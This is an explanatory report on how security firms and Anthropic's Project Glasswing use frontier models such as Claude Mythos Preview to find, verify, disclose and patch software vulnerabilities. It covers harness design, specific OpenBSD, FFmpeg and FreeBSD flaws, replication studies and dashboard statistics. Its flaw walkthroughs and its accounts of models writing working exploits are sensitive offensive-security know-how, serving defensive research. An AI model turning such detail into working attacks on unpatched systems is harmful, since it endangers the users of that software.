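# How security firms use frontier AI models to find and fix software flaws before attackers do

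## How a security firm tests software with an AI model

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over a machine or read private data. Security firms are paid to find these mistakes before criminals do. They now do part of this search with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A firm gives a model a copy of a program in an isolated computing environment, instructs it to look for a flaw that an attacker could use, checks its findings, and reports the real flaws to the people who can fix them. Software vendors search their own products the same way. AI laboratories also run these searches, both to get software fixed and to learn what their models can do.

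*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, traces the use of AI to find software flaws to 2024, when Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown flaws in real programs. It reports that by October 2025, AI agents had found, proved and repaired flaws without human help. The practice became a large undertaking in April 2026, when the AI laboratory Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. Testing AI products for their own weaknesses, such as prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), is a different activity.

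### Flaws, and the older ways of finding them

Suppose a phone's video player reserves enough memory for a film title of 100 characters, but its programmer forgot to check that the title fits. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow. Short titles cause no problems, but an attacker can build a video file with a title so long that the extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and make the player run code the attacker chose. That file is an exploit, a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack.

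The flaw is a zero-day as long as the player's makers do not know about it. Once they release a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, it becomes an N-day. It is then publicly known but still present on every phone whose owner has not installed the update. N-days are valuable to attackers because they can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

Two of the main ways people have looked for such flaws are code review and penetration testing. In code review, a programmer reads the source code, which works well for mistakes visible on one page but badly for those that arise between distant parts of a large program. In penetration testing, hired specialists attack a running system with an adversary's tools. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, compares this to a health check at the doctor's. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing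 (Pen testing)* gives the agency's definition, which includes a warning against using such tests as the main way to find vulnerabilities. It likens them instead to a financial audit, which shows whether a company's own controls work. Testers try only what they have time for, and as ITPro's *Penetration testing* points out, they can prove that a system is vulnerable but never that it is secure.

A fuzzer automatically feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. The free service OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for more than 1,300 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. But GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that serious flaws survive in some projects that have been enrolled for years. Fuzzers tend to miss flaws that only a very unlikely input triggers. They also miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website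 showing one customer another customer's bill.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that reviewers and fuzzers missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service. In the common H.264 format, each picture consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Table entries can't exceed 65,535, and the code uses that number to mark a block that belongs to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices can go higher. This does no harm in ordinary video, which has a handful of slices per picture. But if someone builds a picture with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice gets the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real, writes outside its own memory and crashes.

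The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Random input is very unlikely to produce a picture with 65,536 slices, but anyone who reads the code and notices that the two numbers have different sizes can work out that figure. Mythos Preview found the flaw without human guidance.

### A run, step by step

The firm first chooses a target, mainly by how exposed the software is. A program that handles data from strangers on the internet deserves more attention than one that doesn't. The tester also needs the right to examine the code. Anyone can examine open-source code, but Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires authorisation for closed products.

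The firm next sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems. Carlini and colleagues use a container, a sealed-off compartment on a computer, which has no internet connection and holds the program and its source code. Software called a harness gives the model tools, divides the work among copies of it and collects the results. The instruction is a short paragraph that essentially asks the model to find a security vulnerability in the program.

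Without further direction, many copies of the model would find the same flaw hundreds of times. So the harness first has the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet or checks passwords may get a 5. The harness then starts each copy on a different file, working from the highest rating down.

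A copy of the model reads the code and guesses what might go wrong. It runs the program to test the guess, adding diagnostic output or attaching a debugger where that helps, and revises the guess if the program behaves properly. It repeats this until it either concludes that there is no flaw or writes a report with a demonstration of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. For a live system, such as a test copy of a web shop, the process is much the same, except that the model sends requests and studies the replies.

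The demonstration is the most important part of the report, because language models can fluently describe flaws that do not exist. Lbath and colleagues use the term "proof of vulnerability" for an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Memory errors can be checked almost mechanically, because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program accesses memory it should not, so a false claim triggers no warning. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason, so their very low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other kinds of flaws. For the web shop, the proof might be one customer's invoice, fetched while logged in as another customer, and someone still has to decide whether the shop's rules forbid that.

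At this stage the report is an unchecked candidate finding. In the set-up just described, a fresh copy of the model assesses whether the flaw is real and worth pursuing, which filters out flaws that only arise in very obscure circumstances. People then triage the finding by reproducing the flaw, deciding whether it is real and rating how serious it is. They look for an existing fix and write to the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, who in open source is often an unpaid volunteer. A good report includes a proposed patch.

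The maintainer still has to make sure that a patch removes the cause without breaking something else. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The last step is deployment, when users install the new version. In companies, a patch for software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. AI models have sped up the early steps far more than these late ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by May 2026 progress, once limited by finding flaws, was limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them.

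### Searching, checking and measuring

Security firms do three jobs in this field, including searching for flaws and checking reported ones. A firm that searches runs the process above on its own products or a customer's and produces a list of flaws. A firm that checks starts with someone else's list. Six outside firms do this for Anthropic. They reproduce each finding, assess whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report for the maintainer. Their verdicts are independent of the model but less independent of Anthropic, which hired them. Maintainers provide another check because they will notice a bad report.

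To measure what a model can do, a firm may test it on software with planted flaws or on old flaws with known answers. The number of repairs that follow doesn't matter for this purpose. Such tests treat finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Carlini and colleagues, for example, thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from the FFmpeg flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which helps intruders as well as defenders.

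One company can do more than one of these jobs, but the numbers from each job measure different things. The number of flaws found in a firm's own code is poor evidence of how a model compares with other models, and a benchmark score does not show that any flaws were fixed.

### Severity, catalogues and deadlines

Testers rate a flaw's severity as critical, high, medium or low, according to the harm it could do. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, one flaw was rated critical because it let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents browsers use to recognise a bank's website, and so run a fake bank site that looks legitimate. Another wolfSSL flaw, a two-byte overflow in code that handles a certificate's dates, was rated low. On the dashboard where Anthropic publishes its findings, the model, the checking firm and the maintainer may each give a rating, and these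 ratings may differ, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's judgement, because the maintainer knows best how people use the software.

Both flaws have a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities; the forgery flaw is CVE-2026-5194. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records include the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to AI. The catalogue is also incomplete because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without any public notice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, KEV, which includes only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

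People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a patch or a deadline, commonly 90 days. Publishing immediately would help attackers, but telling only the maintainer might mean waiting years for a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, long followed a variant set out in its *90+30 policy*. If a vendor shipped a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77, which gave users 30 days to update. A patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch, the team normally published the details on day 90.

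A 90-day disclosure deadline made sense while repairs took people weeks and nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that neither assumption still holds, because models now help to write fixes and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company reports seeing more rediscovery, though it gives no rate. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if their severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a slower schedule for Project Zero. From 13 November 2026, Project Zero will publish flaws a flat 90 days after reporting them, and this period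 will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

The two policies differ on severity and on when to publish technical details. Anthropic gives less severe flaws more time, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic will usually withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Project Zero has dropped its waiting period, arguing that attackers can use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

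Maintainers may not be able to keep up. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects some to "burn out and give up". In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, Lbath and colleagues found that the median repair took between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. However, that programme allows vendors 120 days, so they have little reason to finish in 30. Chrome's developers come much closer to the new 30-day limit, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026. Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic, for example, may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it cuts the period to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

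### What a true positive rate leaves out

Firms most often quote the true positive rate, also called precision, which is the share of checked findings that prove real. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and a model submits 20 reports, of which checkers confirm 18. The true positive rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Recall, the share of the program's flaws that the test finds, is 18 out of 100, or 18%, which leaves 82 flaws that someone else could find. If the program had contained only those 18 flaws, recall would have been 100%; with 1,000 flaws, it would have been 1.8%. The true positive rate would be 90% in all three cases because it does not depend on how many flaws the program contains.

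Even the 18 true positives may overstate the gain, because Anthropic counts any real flaw as a true positive, including those already reported and those the maintainer does not intend to fix. If five of the 18 were already known and the maintainer declined to fix three others, the run would lead to ten new repairs.

The rate is still useful because it shows how much of a reviewer's time goes on false alarms. Testers can also measure it, since, as Lbath and colleagues note, people can check every report a system delivers, while the flaws it misses in real software are unknown. To calculate recall, someone has to know the flaws beforehand, as the makers of benchmarks do. On one benchmark, CyberGym, models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*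 (2026). CyberGym uses prepared targets with flaws that people had already found, and a model that finds 85% of them may find a much smaller share of the flaws hidden in a web browser.

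## Anthropic's search of open-source code with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. These partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers prepare.

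Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues, who tested it for Anthropic, write that nobody trained it specifically to break software, and that its ability to do so came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. If that is right, other developers' models will acquire the same ability as they get better at programming. Anthropic said it started the project for this reason, to give defenders a head start. It did not put the model on general sale in April, and has since widened access in steps.

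While the partners looked at their own systems, a small team at Anthropic spent several weeks searching open-source projects. Most of what outsiders know about the model's early results comes from that team's account.

### The search and its automatic check

The team's harness assigned each copy of the model one file to search in an offline container, starting with the most promising files, and used a final copy to filter the reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, people gave no help after the first instruction in almost all cases.

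The harness isn't specific to any one program, so the team could use it on an operating system and then on a video library. Because each copy of the model gets its own file, the search also covers files that a human expert with only a week would skip, assuming someone had already checked them. The model has time to examine these files, and some of the oldest flaws were in them.

For closed-source programs, the team first had the model reconstruct plausible source code from the finished program. Other copies of the model then searched that code for flaws and checked possible flaws against the original program. The team did this offline and followed the rules of each vendor's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

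Nearly all the published examples are memory errors. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on them. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which allow such errors. Experts have audited this code so often that the easy flaws are gone, so finding the rest is a hard test. The team also had long experience with memory errors. Finally, AddressSanitizer can confirm a report, so no one has to trust the model. By publication, the team had found no false alarms in its FFmpeg work. All 112 reports sent to Firefox from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had proved real.

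That check proves that a certain input makes the program misuse memory, but it does not show how much harm an attacker could do with that input. It also does not help with logic flaws, where the program runs as written but the code itself is wrong. For example, a login page that admits a user without a password does not crash, and neither does a cryptography library that accepts a forged certificate.

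The team also reports many logic flaws, including ways to bypass passwords and two-factor codes, and ways for strangers to make themselves administrators of a web application. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have their near-perfect check for logic flaws. They gave no details of the web application flaws they had disclosed because none had a patch in April. At launch, readers therefore had to rely mostly on Anthropic's word that the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does.

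### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, the protocol that makes sure data sent over the internet arrives complete and in order. TCP numbers every byte, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender resends whatever is missing. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported an extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes.

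Suppose the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of holes, which now has one entry, bytes 11 to 14. When another acknowledgement arrives, the sender's code deletes any hole that the new range fills. If the new range begins beyond byte 20, the code also adds a new hole to the end of the list.

The code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range made sense but never checked the start. That alone is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Second, if one acknowledgement both deleted the only hole and added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, which crashed the whole machine. This looks impossible to trigger, because the range must start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the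 hole and after byte 20 to add a new one.

TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits, so they restart from zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result was negative. That works if the numbers are less than 2,147,483,648 apart, as they always are in normal traffic. But an attacker can claim a range that starts at 2,147,483,659. Subtracting 11 gives 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the largest positive number this format can hold, so the computer treats the result as negative and the range as starting before the hole. Subtracting 20 gives 2,147,483,639, which still fits, so the computer also treats the range as starting after byte 20. This meets both conditions, and the machine crashes.

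Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way as often as they liked, but they could not read its data or take control of it. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) describes the fix, which rejects ranges that start before the oldest unacknowledged byte.

Random testing has almost no chance of triggering this crash. Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, reproduced the crash and narrowed the trigger to two numbers out of 4.3 billion, as he recounts in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). Someone reading the code, by contrast, has to notice a missing check, see what its absence allows, and remember how the subtraction behaves at its limit.

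### What the search cost

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50. The search also produced several dozen other findings, all less serious.

The $50 figure is accurate but nearly useless, as Carlini and colleagues themselves point out, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone planning a similar search needs to know how many of the thousand runs found the flaw, which they don't report. If only one did, finding it again could be expected to cost something like $20,000. If 20 did, the expected cost would be about $1,000.

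David and Gervais add that a cost means little without a stopping rule. A team that fixes its budget in advance and reports everything it finds is measuring something different from a team that keeps going until it finds something impressive. Dividing the total by the number of findings gives a few hundred dollars each, but that average counts the crash in OpenBSD the same as far less important mistakes.

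Even $20,000 is cheap compared with paying human experts to search a whole operating system, but it excludes much of the later work. People still had to check the reports, and maintainers had to write the patches.

### A hard flaw to find and an easy one to misjudge

The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found the 16-year-old flaw in the H.264 decoder, where a slice number could match the marker for an empty position, and others in the code for the newer H.265 and AV1 formats. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the flaws by version 8.1.

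According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had executed the faulty H.264 line five million times without catching the problem. Testers often measure these tools, called fuzzers, by how much of a program's code they reach, and by that measure the line was thoroughly tested. But only one slice number causes the collision, and runs with small slice numbers don't test it.

The same example shows that a flaw that has gone unnoticed for years is not necessarily serious. This one survived years of expert attention, but it may be of little use to a criminal because the collision lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the proper memory area. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical.

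A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was more serious than someone reading the code might have assumed. For 17 years, its file-sharing server had copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96. Compilers normally place a guard value next to such a space and add a check that stops the program if anything overwrites it. Here the compiler had left the guard out, because the space held whole numbers and the setting FreeBSD used only protected text. To report the most severe flaws first, the team had asked the model to write exploits. Mythos Preview produced a working one that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the server.

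Carlini and colleagues conclude that building an exploit is a good way to rate a flaw. This is a fair point for defenders, but it also means that a thorough defensive search produces a collection of working attacks.

### The trial on a thousand projects

To measure how much better one model is than another, Anthropic runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. These projects have about 7,000 entry points, places where a fuzzer can feed data into the program. Each model gets one run per entry point. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the attacker fully controls which instructions the program executes next.

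Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100. Each reached tier 3 once and got no further. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. All ten were in fully patched software.

Mythos Preview therefore caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as its predecessors. The larger gain was in turning a flaw into control of the program, the top tier, where the count rose from none to ten. This comparison is better than any showcase because Anthropic ran every model the same number of times on the same projects. It is still an internal test of one kind of flaw, and the crash rate of about 8% of entry points does not show how many flaws the model missed.

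Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, describes a smaller version of the test. It covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects, and testers already knew that some input causes a crash at each one. It also uses a different scale, so its results can't be compared with April's. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, a model from outside the Mythos line, found a flaw in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials and took full control of 17, 13 and 4 targets, respectively. The test may have become too easy to separate the models at finding flaws, but they still differ clearly at exploiting them.

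### Were the examples typical?

Carlini and colleagues selected some flaws to describe but had little choice but to withhold most of the others. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the withheld findings, the team published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document. Once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it existed in that form in April. The hash doesn't reveal what a document contains, however, and the team concedes that the documents could be empty.

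So readers could inspect only a handful of the thousands of flaws claimed. The OpenBSD flaw was previously unknown, so the model cannot have memorised it, and this one case is enough to prove that the model can find such flaws. But hand-picked cases do not show how often the model succeeds or whether finding the flaws required a restricted model. Other firms could test the second question immediately by checking other models' findings against the public patches.

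AISLE, a firm with its own AI system for finding flaws, did so within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist Stanislav Fort reports the results for eight models, most of them cheap or open-weight (anyone can download and run them). He gave each model the faulty function, asked once, and allowed no tools. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge). On the OpenBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole chain, but Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model and the expertise built into that system, which is also what AISLE sells.

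Fort supplies evidence for two large corrections to this result. A reader had given the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 runs produced a false alarm. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that calls the code vulnerable both before and after the repair has not really detected the flaw, so "eight out of eight" is much weaker evidence of detection than it appears.

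The other correction is that Fort gave the models the right function, often with a hint, such as advice to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, so they never had to search. Fort says plainly that his results are therefore an upper limit on what the models would manage alone. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people cited the study for far more than it had shown.

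### From the function to the whole file

Three other groups made the task harder by giving the models the whole file. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried five publicly available models eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the function alone. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, having the model split the file into pieces for separate copies to examine. David and Gervais, of University College London, gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, with three attempts per flaw.

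In the table, success on OpenBSD means fully explaining the flaw, while success on FreeBSD means at least naming the right function as the main problem.

| Test | What the models received | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, often with hints | 1 of 8 models | 8 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The function | 4 of 40 runs | 24 of 24 runs by the three proprietary models |
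| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs | 2 of 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, divided up by the model | 3 of 6 runs | 6 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 0 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 runs |

In Semgrep's tests, proprietary models identified the faulty FreeBSD function every time when given only that function, but almost never listed it first when given the whole file. Semgrep likens finding a flaw to doing original research, and checking a known answer to reproducing someone else's research, which is much easier. Even for the OpenBSD function, one of the four full explanations in Semgrep's tests concluded that the code was safe.

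Semgrep and Vidoc Security both gave Opus 4.6 the OpenBSD file, but the model missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs and found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. The samples are tiny, but the most obvious difference between the two methods is that Vidoc Security had the model divide the file into pieces first. For the FreeBSD file this produced 42 pieces, and the copy of the model that received the piece containing the flaw was in nearly the same position as Fort's models, though nobody had pointed to the spot. This supports Fort's argument about the system around the model more than his own first test does.

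Even with the files divided up, GPT-5.4 failed on the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and both models had only partial success with the FFmpeg flaw. Vidoc Security also started from files it knew to be faulty, and it does not report how many false alarms the other pieces produced. It puts the cost at under $30 a file. At that rate, scanning the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, could cost up to about $1 million, so the ranking step in Anthropic's harness matters a great deal.

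David and Gervais counted 6 matches in 54 attempts across their six flaws, five by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude. The models could only read the source, and each stage was limited to 15 minutes. They submitted 53 candidate findings, usually a plausible problem elsewhere in the same file, which the scoring counted as a miss even where the problem might have been real. The paper calls its Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the single Claude match is probably weak evidence about the models of 2026.

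### Searches of whole projects with public models

Fort's second study, *System Over Model*, removed that help. He built a very simple scanner that sends every file of a project to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws in it, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. The scanner never runs the program. Fort used it to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. The scan took ten hours. All his tests, including this scan and one of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100 in total.

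Hundreds of candidate findings remained after the model reviewed its own results. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and found that several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one and began fixing it, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in a major operating system without being told where to look.

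Fort's claim to have matched Mythos Preview on its famous FreeBSD flaw is weaker. GPT-5.4-nano detected the flaw in two of three runs when given the right file. In a scan of the full kernel, that report would have been one of hundreds, and Fort does not show that it would have ranked in the top 40. His cost comparison is also loose. He compares the price of his scanner with Anthropic's tens of thousands of dollars, but the sums Anthropic published were for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and they paid for dozens of findings and for models that ran the software to test suspected flaws.

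Provos offers better evidence, because his harness requires the model to demonstrate a flaw. He first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for a mistake he had made himself in 1998. It identified the flaw by reading the code but could not start OpenBSD to prove it. He then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it could crash a live system, though this only replicated a known flaw in code he had picked for the purpose. Afterwards he improved the harness and ran it on four widely used open-source projects, where it found flaws that nobody had reported. In one library, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory error and wrote the test that confirmed it. Provos reports on the APNIC blog that a single investigation cost $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus.

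Provos still needed people or stronger models for the last steps, such as judging how severe a flaw was. A smaller model that would run on an ordinary workstation could not operate his harness. He has not named the projects because the repairs are under way.

### The model or the money

Anthropic never claimed that only Mythos Preview could find flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they urged defenders to start using it at once. They credit Mythos Preview with finding more flaws and more serious ones, but above all with writing exploits. The replications barely tested the claim about exploits. Fort asked his models to outline an attack on FreeBSD and got some sensible plans, but he didn't ask any of them to build it. Vidoc Security did not try to reproduce the exploit either.

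In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, weighed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and drew a similar distinction between exploiting flaws and finding them. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly because of its exploits. It was unsure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more high and critical vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI suspects that the model's practical advantage in searching is that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws matter, either of which would save reviewers a lot of time.

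David and Gervais describe an experiment that could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money spent. It would use a fixed harness that ranks all of a project's files, with a stopping rule published beforehand. It would also include code without known flaws and penalize models that report vulnerabilities everywhere.

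## How many of the reported flaws were checked and fixed

Since 22 May 2026, Anthropic has published a dashboard that tracks its open-source findings from candidate flaw to patch. It leaves out the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners find in their own products, which make up most of the project's output. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from the partners between April and July, and 5,500 from Anthropic's own search between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey, and outsiders cannot trace it to particular fixes. Patrick Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source search.

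### Two routes to a maintainer

On the first route, one of the six outside firms triages a finding before the maintainer hears of it. Findings that look critical or high in severity go first. When rating severity, the firm uses knowledge the model lacks about how people use the project. The maintainer, not the firm, later decides whether the flaw is worth fixing.

In the second route, Anthropic bypasses the firms and sends the model's findings straight to the maintainer. In May, Anthropic said it did this when maintainers asked for unchecked findings. By November, it said it also did this in other cases, and warned that these reports may contain false alarms.

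Reports sent this way made up 71% of the total by May and 63% by November. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure policy, under which a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding the company reports.

### From candidate to patch

The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures cover all the Claude models used in the search, so part of the growth comes from counting more models' findings.

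| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of reviewed) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0% of confirmed) |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4% of candidates) |
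| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 (90.9% of reported) | 3,635 (71.5% of reported) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reported) | 629 (12.4% of reported) |

Maintainers had patched 0.4% of all candidates by May and 1.7% by November. These percentages are low partly because most candidates never reached anyone who could patch them. The share of reported flaws that have been patched is a fairer measure, and it doubled. A flaw counts as patched here once the maintainer has released a fix, even if users have not installed it yet.

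In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for these silent patches, was probably missing some.

The first reason no longer explains much, because by 2 November every report sent by 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, which is very unlikely, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596. The maximum may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since stopped counting some reports that turned out to be duplicates.

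Maintainers patched a larger share of the serious flaws than of the rest. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic estimated to be of critical or high severity (14%), and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have been patched, and most of the serious ones had not been by May.

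The table also shows that by November, the firms had confirmed 4,147 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after review, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these need no report because the maintainer already knows about them. But Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. The maintainers of the affected software may not know these flaws exist.

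### What the 94.2% covers

Anthropic treats the 94.2% true positive rate as only a proxy for impact because the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a small test in which penetration testers assessed 97 critical and high-severity findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. One finding was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The true positive rate was 99% by the dashboard's definition, which counts duplicates, but only 88% of the findings gave maintainers something new. If the same proportion of the firms' 6,009 confirmed findings were duplicates, that would be about 690.

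The reviewed findings were also unlikely to be a random sample, according to a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Anthropic's May figures support this. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) critical or high, but that group made up 1,752 of the roughly 1,900 findings that reviewers had assessed (92%). If both counts cover the same reviews, people had checked 28% of the candidates rated critical or high and under 1% of the other 16,817.

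The May rate of 90.8% was almost no evidence about most of the candidates. By November, the firms had reviewed more medium- and low-severity findings, but 31,590 candidates still had no outside review. Based on the published counts, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every one is real. Only reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed findings could narrow that range much.

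### How severe the flaws were

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The May result was much worse. Of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated critical or high, reviewers confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as critical or high. Another 493 were real but less severe, and 165 were not real flaws.

Part of the difference comes from how the figures were calculated. The May figure counts false alarms as failed ratings and excludes findings rated medium or low, on which the reviewer and model might agree. Leaving out the false alarms raises it to 69%, still well short of 89%.

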